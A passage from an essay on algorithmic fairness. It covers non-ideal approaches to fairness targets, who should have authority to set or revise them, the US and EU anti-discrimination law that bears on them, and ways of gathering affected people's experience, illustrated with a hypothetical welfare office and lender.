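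Such measures miss some wrongs, such as a judge denying everyone parole. Fazelpour and Lipton analyse that case using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between what people are due in comparison with others and what they are due regardless of how others are treated, such as a decision based on the facts of their case. Measures can also miss comparative wrongs if the analyst takes the groups from a legal list. For example, an employer might mark down short or heavy workers although height and weight are irrelevant to the job, and an analyst who compares only races and sexes will not detect the bias. Automated decisions could create new disadvantaged groups in this way.

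Measures also ignore causes, treating gaps of the same size as equally unfair. That is desirable in a measure of income inequality, which should not depend on who the rich and poor are, but Fazelpour and Lipton think it is a defect in a measure of discrimination. Their example is admission to American colleges, where East Asian students appear to be favoured and Black students are underrepresented compared with white students. Both gaps violate demographic parity. But historical and institutional discrimination produced the gap for Black students, while the gap for East Asian students emerged despite such discrimination. A college that simply minimised both gaps would admit fewer East Asian students, even though their group has itself faced discrimination.

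A remedy that ignores causes can backfire. In a 2018 study, Lipton, Chouldechova and Julian McAuley examined learning methods that aim for demographic parity without using gender in the decision. With data on applicants to a graduate programme in computer science, they showed that such a method would rely on clues to gender, such as the applicant's subfield. It would raise the admission rate for women by favouring subfields that more women already choose. Here is how that could work in an invented department with 300 applicants and 90 places:

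| | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 60 | 12 | 18 |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Women, machine learning | 40 | 14 | 12 |
| Men, machine learning | 160 | 56 | 48 |

Before the change, the department admits 26% of women and 32% of men. Afterwards it admits 30% of both, so it has reached its target. But it now admits fewer women in machine learning, where they are already scarce, and future applicants have a reason to avoid the field.

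The remaining failure is that nobody can tell from a gap who must act. If girls get a worse education and an employer later hires fewer women, the employer's figures do not separate the school's contribution to the gap from the employer's. Even if they did, the employer would still have to decide whether it ought to make up for the school. Fazelpour and Lipton say that decision requires information "not captured in the entries of confusion matrices". They do not supply a rule, and say the field still needs a framework for deciding when a decision-maker should intervene.

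Fazelpour and Lipton also read the impossibility theorems as "a frank confirmation" that the world is not ideal, whereas some people take them to prove that fairness is impossible. The lender controls its own predictions but not the circumstances in which women came to miss more payments, so it cannot remove every gap by adjusting its model. Since closing one gap may widen another, an instruction to get closer to the ideal is incomplete until someone decides which gaps matter most.

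This last point is right, but the claim about an unjust world needs another premise. Base rates can differ without injustice. Eighty-year-olds have more strokes than thirty-year-olds, and a hospital that scored both for risk would face the same conflict in a just society. The theorems are evidence of injustice only if one already believes the groups would have equal base rates in a just world.

Fazelpour and Lipton recommend that organizations instead find out what causes a disparity and then judge a proposed remedy by its effects on the whole system over time. They criticize most existing evaluations for considering only the model's own statistics at a single moment. Causal research still requires moral judgement, because researchers must decide which causes are relevant and how to describe them. Even race is not a simple input, because unemployment or imprisonment can change how other people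 classify someone's race. The paper gives no example of an organization that has used this method to revise a target, so the main support for the method is the failures of the alternative.

### Six non-ideal approaches

Fazelpour and Lipton left open what a non-ideal approach would look like in practice. Sahlgren describes six such approaches, which organizations can combine. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the lender.

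| Approach | Main idea | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negativist | Explain and reduce recognised wrongs without first defining a fair model | Find out why clerks excuse men's late payments, and stop it |
| Comparativist | Rank the available models instead of looking for a perfect one | Compare the model with its loan officers on several measures |
| Transitional | Keep the ideal as a long-term goal and look for acceptable steps towards it | Aim for equal refusal rates eventually, without making loans that borrowers cannot repay |
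| Avoiding upstream idealization | Take account of the past injustice behind the data | Trace how far unequal pay explains women's missed payments |
| Avoiding downstream idealization | Follow what happens between a prediction and its consequences | Check whether staff overrule the model more often for men |
| Partial compliance | Expect some people and organizations not to do their share | Plan for rival lenders that continue to refuse women unfairly |

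Not all of these approaches revise the target. The transitional approach keeps it fixed and changes only how to reach it, so an organization can adopt a non-ideal approach and still refuse to reconsider its idea of fairness. The comparativist approach can do without a target. Sahlgren cites Michelle Lee and Luciano Floridi, who propose choosing a model that is "better on multiple dimensions in relation to any existing process or model". As Sahlgren points out, a lender can rank models by the size of a gap without aiming for zero. But the lender still has to make a value judgement about which gap to measure.

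If one lender neglects its duty to women, what do the other lenders owe them? This question arises under partial compliance but not in an ideal world. Sahlgren reports three answers distinguished by the philosopher Richard North: the others owe what they owed before, they must also take on the neglected share, or their own duty lapses. The second answer is attractive to borrowers, but it could ruin a small lender surrounded by negligent ones. The third would let each lender excuse itself by pointing to another's neglect.

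Sahlgren does not reject ideal theory. Following Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska, he separates the theory of ideals, which is about what is valuable and how values relate, from the theory of institutional design, which is about how to put values into practice. Every design presupposes some view of what is valuable, even if that view is incomplete. Designs can be more or less ideal, depending on factors such as how many facts they take into account and how much compliance they assume. A measure built on simplified assumptions can be useful because it isolates one factor, as a frictionless surface does in physics. It is more likely to stay close to an ambitious ideal, but it offers less guidance in current conditions. A design that makes compromises can guide action now, but a series of compromises may not produce a fairer system.

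Sahlgren therefore recommends moving between the two, for example by testing whether a remedy works in many scenarios or only under narrow assumptions. This is convincing as advice to a research field, but an organization also needs to know what to do when the perspectives lead to different decisions, and Sahlgren offers no general rule for that. The distinction between values and designs is still useful to anyone revising a target. The lender can still believe that nobody should lose a loan because of their sex, while changing its mind about whether equalized odds is a good way to put that into practice.

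### Does revision need a fixed standard after all?

The main objection to revisable targets is logical. Suppose the welfare office replaces equal false positive rates with equal false positive share and calls this an improvement. If the office judges the change by the new target, the claim is circular. If it uses another standard, that standard must itself be either fixed or open to revision in light of a further one. Revision therefore seems either to rely on a fixed standard or to be arbitrary.

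G. A. Cohen's argument in *Facts and Principles* (2003) strengthens the objection. Cohen held that a fact can support a principle only if a further principle explains why the fact matters. For example, the distress that home visits cause applicants is a reason to limit the visits only if it is wrong to cause needless distress. According to Cohen, any such chain of reasons ends in a principle that does not depend on facts. Anderson's hypotheses would then rest on principles that no experience could refute.

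Even if Cohen's thesis is right, it does not imply that targets should be fixed. It concerns what justifies principles, not how people learn which ones they ought to accept, and that learning may require experience. A ban on needless distress is also not a target state, because it does not specify any distribution between north and south. The office could keep the ban while revising its fairness measure several times.

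Another reply, from Sen, is that the standard can be incomplete. People who disagree about what would be perfect may still agree that one option is better than another, and the comparisons they agree on form a partial ranking. Suppose the office retrains its model, and the only change is that it stops flagging 10 northerners and 30 southerners whose applications were in order. The office catches as many serious errors as before, and no applicant is worse off. But the false positive rate, which was 10% in both places, is now 8.3% in the north and 6.7% in the south. Unless the office can clear more northerners, it can return to its target of equal rates only by needlessly investigating 15 more southerners. This gives the office a good reason to revise the target, even if it doesn't know what a perfect target would be.

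Few revisions would get this kind of agreement. Someone who cares only about relative standing would object even to the retrained model, and most revisions are more divisive because they help some people at the expense of others. Moving to equal false positive share could mean fewer needless investigations in the south and more in the north, and no shared ranking will settle whether that trade is fair.

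Anderson answers that we can recognise a wrong before we have any idea what would be best. People could know that slavery was wrong without a theory of the perfect society, and nobody needs a definition of fair sentencing to object to the parole judge. Recognising a wrong is often enough to reject a target, but it helps less in choosing a replacement, since several alternatives may avoid the same wrong. It also requires some standard. Sahlgren accepts that even a comparative approach needs something to judge by, and that non-ideal theory needs at least a partial account of justice or injustice. A sense of being wronged can also be mistaken. Applicants whom an office has treated leniently for years may feel wronged when it begins to treat them like everyone else.

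Rawls's method of mutual adjustment answers the dilemma more directly. The office starts with the principle that every applicant whose papers are in order should run the same risk of investigation. The southerners then point to a neighbourhood where the office needlessly investigates 90 people in every thousand, which seems to count against the principle. The office might keep the principle and conclude that the burden, though real, is not unfair. Or it might qualify the principle by adding a ceiling on needless investigations in any one area. It would then have to test the ceiling on other cases, such as an area where fraud suddenly rises and the ceiling prevents the office from responding. At each step the office judges one belief by the others and may later revise any of them, so it can use a standard today without treating it as permanent.

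The weakness of this method is that beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. Officials who share a prejudice could bring all their principles and judgements into agreement with it. Two groups that start with different judgements could also end up with different sets of beliefs that are each consistent.

These replies show that revising the target need not be arbitrary, but an organization still needs a standard for judging revisions. It should be able to justify a change by something other than the new target itself, such as the number of people it needlessly investigates. If it offers that justification only after seeing which target gives it the better score, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse.

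### If moral truths exist independently of us, and if they do not

Moral realists believe that there are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks. On that view, there may be a correct answer to what fairness requires of the welfare office, but the office could easily be wrong about it. Astronomers, similarly, revised their estimates of the distance to the Sun many times, although the distance did not depend on their estimates. A realist therefore has good reason to treat targets as hypotheses. A realist also has reason to keep examining a target that nobody complains about, because on this view the end of complaints is only evidence that the target is fair, not what makes it fair.

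Among those who reject realism, some constructivists hold that moral standards are those people would accept under suitable conditions, such as reasoning together as equals. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as approval or commitment, instead of describing independent facts. Both views allow for mistakes. Officials can be wrong about the effects of an investigation, or find that two of their commitments conflict, and a revised target can be better by standards they would endorse after correcting these errors. Error theorists hold that no moral claim is true. They cannot say that any target is really fair, but they can still ask whether it serves the purposes for which people adopted it.

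None of these positions gives an organization a reason to treat its first target as final. They differ more over how to interpret a disagreement that remains after everyone has the same information and has thought it through. If northerners and southerners still want different targets, a realist will usually conclude that at least one side is mistaken. On many anti-realist views, neither side may be mistaken, and further evidence might not settle the matter. The office has to use some target in the meantime, so even a realist who is sure that a right answer exists needs a fair way to choose a target before anyone has found that answer.

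## Who may set the target and who may change it

The welfare office has to make decisions before philosophers agree, so somebody needs the authority to choose a target and to replace it later. In practice, whoever builds the model often makes the choice. The other candidates are moral theorists, legislatures and courts, members of the public who deliberate together, and the people subject to the system.

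### The candidates

The case for the office is that its staff can quickly work out how a new measure would change the number of investigations, and they have to answer for the errors they miss. But they would also be judging their own work. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, sees this weakness in technology companies, whose published ethics principles tend to be abstract and give outsiders no means of enforcing them. Having professional bodies write technical standards is only a partial remedy because, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) points out in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, experts and interest groups then settle political questions among themselves.

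Knowing how many southerners a target would spare does not qualify anyone to decide how many northerners should take their place. The office can fairly reply that nobody will choose a target well without its figures, but that is a reason to make it publish them.

Moral theorists specialise in checking whether a reason is sound, whereas a poll only measures how many people accept it. Even if most residents wanted the office to investigate immigrants first, that would not make it fair. But theorists disagree with one another, so whoever appoints the theorist largely chooses the target. Residents who reject the theory would also have no reason to obey it. Theorists can still help without making the final decision, by finding counterexamples that a proposal's supporters have missed.

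Legislatures have an authority that theorists lack, because voters can remove legislators. A statute also binds every office and lender, and courts allow a single person to challenge what the majority wants. But Lin notes that lawmakers often lack the expertise to keep up with AI, and cites research that found US policy more responsive to industry and the rich than to the middle and working classes. A defender can say that slowness is useful, since people cannot rely on a target that changes every month. The influence of the rich is a separate problem, and one reason to look for other ways of consulting the public.

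One such method is the deliberative mini-public. Organisers select residents at random and give them information and time to discuss a question with the help of moderators. Lin describes two citizens' juries that Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened in 2019 to consider how much accuracy to give up for an AI system that is easier to explain. Some studies suggest that such discussion can correct individual biases and reduce differences in power between participants.

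In the welfare office's case, random selection would leave most juries without an applicant. If the city has 500,000 adults and 2,000 of them are applicants, only about one in ten juries of 25 would include an applicant. Organisers can reserve seats for applicants, but this makes the jury less representative.

Applicants have the most direct claim to a say. A needless investigation harms them, and they know things about it that a confusion matrix does not record. The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that people whom a decision significantly affects should have a part in making it. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that officials owe applicants a hearing even if it does not improve the result, because deciding for people without listening to them fails to treat them as equals.

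Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people care about being heard. In a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, explaining how an algorithm divided goods within a group did not make participants think the division fairer. They did think it fairer when they could discuss and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Participants may have valued the discussion itself, or it may have shown them that the division was already good. Either way, the study measured whether people felt fairly treated, and an unscrupulous office could make people feel that way without changing anything that matters.

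Affected groups want different things. Northerners and southerners both face investigation, and taxpayers pay for missed errors. People affected by a measure have a strong claim to be heard and to have it reconsidered, but a weaker claim to decide alone what others must put up with.

### Wong's proposal

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong (2020) concludes from the impossibility theorems that choosing a measure is primarily a political task. Any choice favours some people's interests over others', such as the judge's over the defendant's in the COMPAS dispute. Wong assumes that several of the competing positions are morally defensible and that no argument will get everyone to agree on one. If people did agree, engineers could simply implement their choice.

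Wong borrows a procedure for such cases from health care. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked when patients should accept an insurer's or health authority's refusal to pay for a treatment, given that budgets are limited and people disagree about priorities. Their answer, which they call accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions on how the insurer or authority decides.

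To see how the conditions work, suppose southern applicants ask the welfare office to replace equal false positive rates with equal false positive shares. The office could refuse, or it could meet the new target in at least two ways. The table shows the results if the office adds or drops flags at random. A real model would select flags more accurately than chance, so it would make fewer errors.

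| | Keep the current measure | Move some flags north | Drop some southern flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners wrongly flagged | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Southerners wrongly flagged | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| Risk for a northerner whose papers are in order | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Risk for a southerner whose papers are in order | 10% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Serious errors caught | 300 | about 294 | 280 |

Publicity, the first condition, requires the office to publish its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that the office must explain in everyday language who would gain and who would lose, and that a choice without such an explanation is illegitimate. A formula on a website would not be enough, but a table like this one would be a good start. Wong credits Northpointe with publishing its measure and reasons for the COMPAS score, but the company did so after ProPublica's criticism, so publicity alone may come too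 late for the people already affected.

Under the relevance condition, a reason counts only if fair-minded people looking for terms that everyone can accept would regard it as relevant. "Our score would improve" does not meet this condition. The southerners' complaint about 90 needless investigations per thousand applicants does, and so does a northerner's objection to running a higher risk than a southerner whose papers are equally good. The condition doesn't determine which of these good arguments should prevail. Critics also say that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded".

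Wong therefore considers a stricter version by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, in which decision-makers should look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, this means choosing the option most acceptable to those who like it least. Decision-makers may not override a badly affected person's claim by appealing to overall efficiency. By this test, dropping southern flags looks better than moving flags north, because it raises no applicant's risk and its main cost is money.

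But the same argument would support dropping more flags, and eventually all of them. To know where to stop, the office has to restate the lost money as claims by particular people, such as applicants who will receive less if the budget runs short.

The revision and appeal condition requires a way to challenge the decision and to change it when new evidence or arguments appear. An ordinary appeal lets an applicant contest one investigation. The southerners would also need a way to contest the measure, since the pattern could be unfair even if every investigation followed the rules. Wong argues that the chance to correct mistakes makes the initial decision less dangerous and gives people who were absent at the start a chance to speak.

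Finally, the regulative condition requires public enforcement of the other three. Without enforcement, the office could receive the southerners' challenge and never act on it.

Wong does not think a vote can replace this exchange of reasons. In a 2018 study, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people recruited online which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use, and proposed building the algorithm from their votes. Voters in such a scheme never have to answer the people they outvote, and the result may also depend on how the organisers combine the ballots. But Wong recognises that a debate that rewards polished arguments can shut out people who tell their experience as a story. The conditions also constrain whoever decides but do not determine who that is, and someone must still choose if the northerners and southerners disagree after a good debate.

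### The case against broad participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that the call rests on weak grounds and is morally short-sighted, and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use so many resources that it causes injustice, and be the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

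The objection about weak grounds starts from the claim that participation is a burden and so needs special justification. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) lists the justifications Himmelreich would accept, which are coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich holds that AI adds none of these to the institutions that use it. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce, because people can no longer opt out of the systems that hospitals, banks and courts have adopted. This is a very broad use of "coerce", since roads and electricity are just as hard to avoid.

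Wielinga and Buijsman have a better reply in the case of the welfare office. Governments use fraud-detection systems that are coercive in the ordinary sense, and civil servants in Dutch municipalities have often developed such systems without a policy decision by elected politicians. By Himmelreich's own criteria, those systems need democratic authority.

The Dutch example also bears on Himmelreich's objection that new bodies would duplicate existing ones. A city council may formally supervise the welfare office but never hear about its fairness measure, because the choice of a denominator looks like a technical detail. The objection is strong if the existing body debates the measure and can change it, since a second assembly would then add little, but weak if that body leaves the decision to a technician.

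Himmelreich observes that the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part, so others will dominate. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, mention other obstacles, including how hard AI systems are to understand and how often they change. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours indirect democratic oversight partly because direct participation would burden citizens.

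Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody, and Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants. Payment would help applicants who cannot afford to miss a shift, but not those who are too ill to attend. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that officials must find other ways to represent such people.

The objection about moral short-sightedness is that a focus on participation neglects other values and creates moral problems of its own. For example, northerners and southerners might meet and agree to shift investigations onto homeless applicants, none of whom came. The office would have listened to everyone in the room, but the outcome would be worse than before. Supporters of participation can accept this. Wielinga and Buijsman themselves say that a system can oppress people even if an elected government ordered it.

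In his last objection, Himmelreich doubts that democracy is a good tool against injustice at all, since majorities can vote to keep their advantages. Lin answers that this argument mainly concerns elections and the adding up of votes, and that deliberation gives a minority a chance to change people's minds. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they allow that democratization may have real drawbacks.

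Himmelreich argues convincingly against involving everyone in everything. The argument is much weaker against the narrower demand that people should be able to challenge how the state measures fairness if it can compel them to hand over bank statements.

### Telling consultation from control

An organization can describe very different arrangements as participation. The clearest way to tell them apart is by what happens when participants disagree with the organization.

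| What the office offers southern applicants | What they can do | What happens if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn which measure the office has chosen and why | The office goes ahead |
| Consultation | Give their views before the office decides | The office considers the objection and may go ahead |
| A veto | Block a proposed change | The existing arrangement continues |
| The decision | Choose the measure | The office carries out their choice |

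Maas and Moreno Inglés use a similar scale, the ladder of participation that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. On its lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein calls tokenism, officials ask for people's views but give them little weight. At the top, which she calls citizen power, people share decisions with officials, take over some of the officials' authority or control the whole process. Consultation becomes a token gesture when no answer could have changed the decision.

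The value of a veto depends on what stays in place after someone uses it. With a veto over new measures, southerners could stop the office from making things worse, but they could not obtain equal false positive share. If northerners had the same veto, they could keep the old measure indefinitely. A veto over using the model at all would be far more powerful, but Maas and Moreno Inglés note that organisers rarely offer one.

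An applicant can judge how much say an office is offering by looking at what it has already decided. If it has signed the contract and chosen the measure, and then calls a meeting about the wording of its letters, the applicants are not choosing a target. Lin suggests asking who sets the questions, and whether the organization will follow advice it dislikes. A promise to publish a reasoned reply by a set date is evidence of serious consultation, and a binding promise to adopt the result is a stronger commitment. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advises the city on welfare policy, found that a right to give advice is not a veto.

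The organization's record may be more informative than its promises. The useful cases are those where participants opposed what it wanted, because a long history of agreement doesn't show how much power participants have, if any.

People can also sit on a committee and still have no influence. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus's work on what goes wrong when institutions include people from marginalised groups. The institution may use their knowledge mainly to make its own plans run smoothly. It may also invite their testimony and then judge it by standards the testimony cannot meet, as the welfare office would if it asked applicants to document that a home visit had humiliated them. Researchers call it "participation washing" when an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to make its decisions look legitimate.

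Even a sincere participation programme can leave power with those who already held it. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and identified several assumptions they shared but seldom discussed. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps started outside the technology industry. A company can also pay for procedures that collect public views without agreeing to be bound by those views.

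### What the law already fixes

Whoever chooses the target has to work within the law. Under the disparate impact rule in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment in the United States, a practice that treats everyone alike can be unlawful if it excludes a disproportionate share of a particular group, such as people of one race or sex. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Workers can still win if they identify an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. The statute therefore requires an employer to justify a practice that produces a large enough gap between groups, but it does not require a gap of zero.

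Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule in their 1978 guidelines to judge whether a gap in selection rates is large enough to indicate adverse impact. Smaller gaps can also count if they are significant, so a ratio of 0.8 does not prove that an employer's selection process is fair. Larger gaps may not count if they are based on very few people.

The federal government turned against this approach in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organizations that receive federal money, including many welfare offices.

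The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has gone further. It has withdrawn its old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

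The loss of data may matter more than the loss of a threshold. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. The agency had used the reports to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). Morrissette (2026) had opposed the plan that summer in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. None of these changes repeals Title VII, and workers can still sue over disparate impact, but they can expect less federal help.

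New York City prescribes a fairness measure but sets no target for it. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must obtain an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, for groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the employer must publish a ratio of 0.75 for women. It can keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

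European Union directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directives contain no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The race directive extends beyond employment to goods, services and social protection, while the directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment and occupation.

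The EU's AI Act adds duties without prescribing a fairness measure. It classes most systems for recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for bias, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the systems. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for these uses. An organization planning a revision can find the date now in force in the consolidated regulation.

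Some revisions may be unlawful, most clearly a separate threshold for each group. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban ended the federal employment service's ranking of test-takers within their own ethnic group. The employer with a ratio of 0.75 therefore cannot give women a lower pass mark, but it can look for questions that do not predict job performance and remove them for everyone.

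An employer is also on safer legal ground if it revises a test before anyone has taken it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after seeing that white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

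A lender that set different cut-offs for men and women would risk breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits sex discrimination in lending. In Europe, separate cut-offs would normally be direct discrimination unless they qualified as positive action, an exception that the EU's Court of Justice interprets narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for certain jobs. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a preference that allowed employers to consider each male candidate's circumstances.

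Comparing groups after decisions have been made is legally different from treating their members differently when making those decisions. Subject to privacy law, the lender can usually calculate how often it wrongly refuses men and women and still apply one cut-off to both. The welfare office has more freedom to set a separate threshold for the south of the city, since living there is not normally a protected characteristic. But doing so could still lead to a discrimination claim if most people in the south belong to one ethnic group.

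### Dividing the authority

Power over a target can be divided. San Francisco did this in 2019 when it adopted the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which Lin discusses as an example of bottom-up control. The ordinance banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. For other surveillance technology, departments need approval from the elected Board of Supervisors, and the public must have a meaningful say first. The ordinance calls for giving that input significant weight, but the word "significant" gives the board wide discretion. Voters can also loosen such controls, as they did in March 2024 by approving Proposition E, which allows the police to start using new surveillance technology before seeking approval.

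The welfare office could divide the authority over its fairness measure in several ways:

| Arrangement | What applicants can force | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office consults applicants | At most, a published reply | The office | It judges its own work |
| A citizens' jury makes a recommendation | Nothing, unless they have seats or can call a jury | The city council | The council can follow only the advice it likes |
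| Applicants can demand a review | A new decision by a deadline | The city council | The majority may outvote them again |
| Applicants can veto changes | The survival of the existing measure | The office and the applicants together | A bad measure can last for years |

The right to demand a review seems the best of these for a public office. Suppose 50 applicants can start one. The office then has a month to publish the likely effects of each option, and the council has three months to vote and give its reasons. Southerners can put their complaint on the agenda even if officials think the current measure is working, but they cannot decide alone how many northerners to investigate. The number of signatures needs care, because a small group may never reach 50 however badly the model treats its members. An ombudsman could start a review on their behalf.

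The council might still side with the majority every time. Anti-discrimination law gives some protection, but it may not cover people who are disadvantaged only by where they live. The council could therefore agree in advance on a limit that no review may exceed, such as a maximum number of needless home visits per thousand applicants in any area. It could also suspend the most intrusive checks during a review, so that delay does not always favour the existing measure.

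A private lender has no elected council above it, and its managers answer first to shareholders. The nearest equivalent is a regulator that has to investigate once enough borrowers complain, within limits set by the legislature. Being able to go elsewhere is little help to dissatisfied borrowers if the lender's competitors have bought the same model.

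## Gathering the experience of affected groups and weighing it as evidence

When applicants force a review, the council will probably start with the office's confusion matrix. The matrix has no entry for the shift an applicant gave up to be at home for an inspector, or for the loan that covered the weeks without benefit. The office has no reason to record these things, so the council can learn about them only from applicants.

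Experience can also reveal groups that nobody thought to compare. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) mentions a scheduling tool for Boston's schools that was meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. The tool, which failed for lack of support, proposed start times that were hard on families with children at several schools, especially poorer parents who could not change their working hours. A comparison of racial groups would not have revealed this burden.

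People who never apply are the hardest to see. Suppose 200 southerners whose papers are in order hear about the home visits and decide not to claim. If the model still flags 10% of the remaining southerners whose papers are in order, the number of needless investigations in the south falls from 90 to 70, and the false positive share falls from 9% to 8.75%. Every gap between north and south in the office's table stays the same or shrinks, so the office's fairness figures could improve because it frightened people away.

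### What a complaint contains

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson publicly called Apple's new credit card sexist, saying his credit limit was 20 times his wife's although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women.

A complaint like this can report a fact, describe how bad something is, and make a claim about what is fair. Each needs a different test. Account records can confirm the couple's two credit limits. Whether the lender treats women worse in general is also a question of fact, but one couple's records cannot answer it, so the regulator needed the other applicants' data.

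A low credit limit may only annoy a wealthy couple but be a serious problem for someone leaving a marriage with no credit history of their own. An interviewer can ask what people did as a result, such as borrowing elsewhere or going without, and compare the answers of several people in the same position. Receipts and records of rent arrears help show the harm, but they do not measure humiliation or fear.

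The regulator's finding did not settle whether spouses who share their money ought to get similar limits. That claim has to be tested by argument, which means asking whether the person making it would accept the same rule if it favoured somebody else, what it would imply for couples who keep their money apart, and who would bear the extra risk.

Confusing these tests leads to mistakes on both sides. An official might treat a wrong date in an applicant's letter as proof that the delay did no harm. A southerner who convinces the council that needless home visits are humiliating might think this also proves that northerners should have more of them.

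### Ways of collecting experience

| Method | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Details of a harm and the reasons behind an opinion | How common the experience is, and people who distrust the interviewer |
| Workshops | Disagreements that participants can discuss face to face | Things people will not say in front of officials or neighbours |
| Complaint and appeal records | Specific, dated cases | People who are afraid, have given up or do not know that a model flagged them |
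| Surveys | How common an experience or opinion is | Harms that the questions leave out, and whether respondents understood them |
| Audits led by users | Patterns the organization never looked for | Systems that outsiders cannot test repeatedly |

Complaint records are the cheapest evidence to collect, but they can easily mislead. Suppose the welfare office receives 12 letters about late payments from the north of the city and 9 from the south. It then phones a random sample of wrongly flagged applicants, and 10% of those in the north and 40% of those in the south say the delay made them miss the rent. If those rates hold for everyone the model wrongly flagged, the delay made about 6 in every thousand applicants miss the rent in the north and 36 in the south, even though the north sent more letters.

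In September 2020, Twitter users audited the site's automatic cropping by posting pictures containing a white face and a Black face to see which one it would keep. Many concluded that it tended to keep the white face. The company's larger test, published the next year, found a 4% difference from parity in favour of white people. The users had noticed a real difference, but they could not measure its size from a collection of striking examples. Welfare applicants would struggle to do even this much, since each normally sees one decision about one application.

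### Which measures people choose

Researchers have also studied which fairness measure best matches lay people's judgments. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) used Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to survey 100 people about predictions of reoffending and 100 about predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Respondents chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory. After at most 20 questions, a program identified which of four measures best matched each person's choices.

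Demographic parity matched the judgments of 80% of respondents in the crime case and 73% in the cancer case. The researchers had expected people to prefer equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. But the format may have favoured demographic parity, because respondents could easily see whom an algorithm flagged but had to check each prediction against the outcome to find errors. When the researchers showed the disparities to a smaller group of respondents, demographic parity still matched the judgments of 17 out of 20 in the crime case, but only 9 out of 20 in the cancer case. The main experiment also left out equal false positive rates, the measure ProPublica emphasised.

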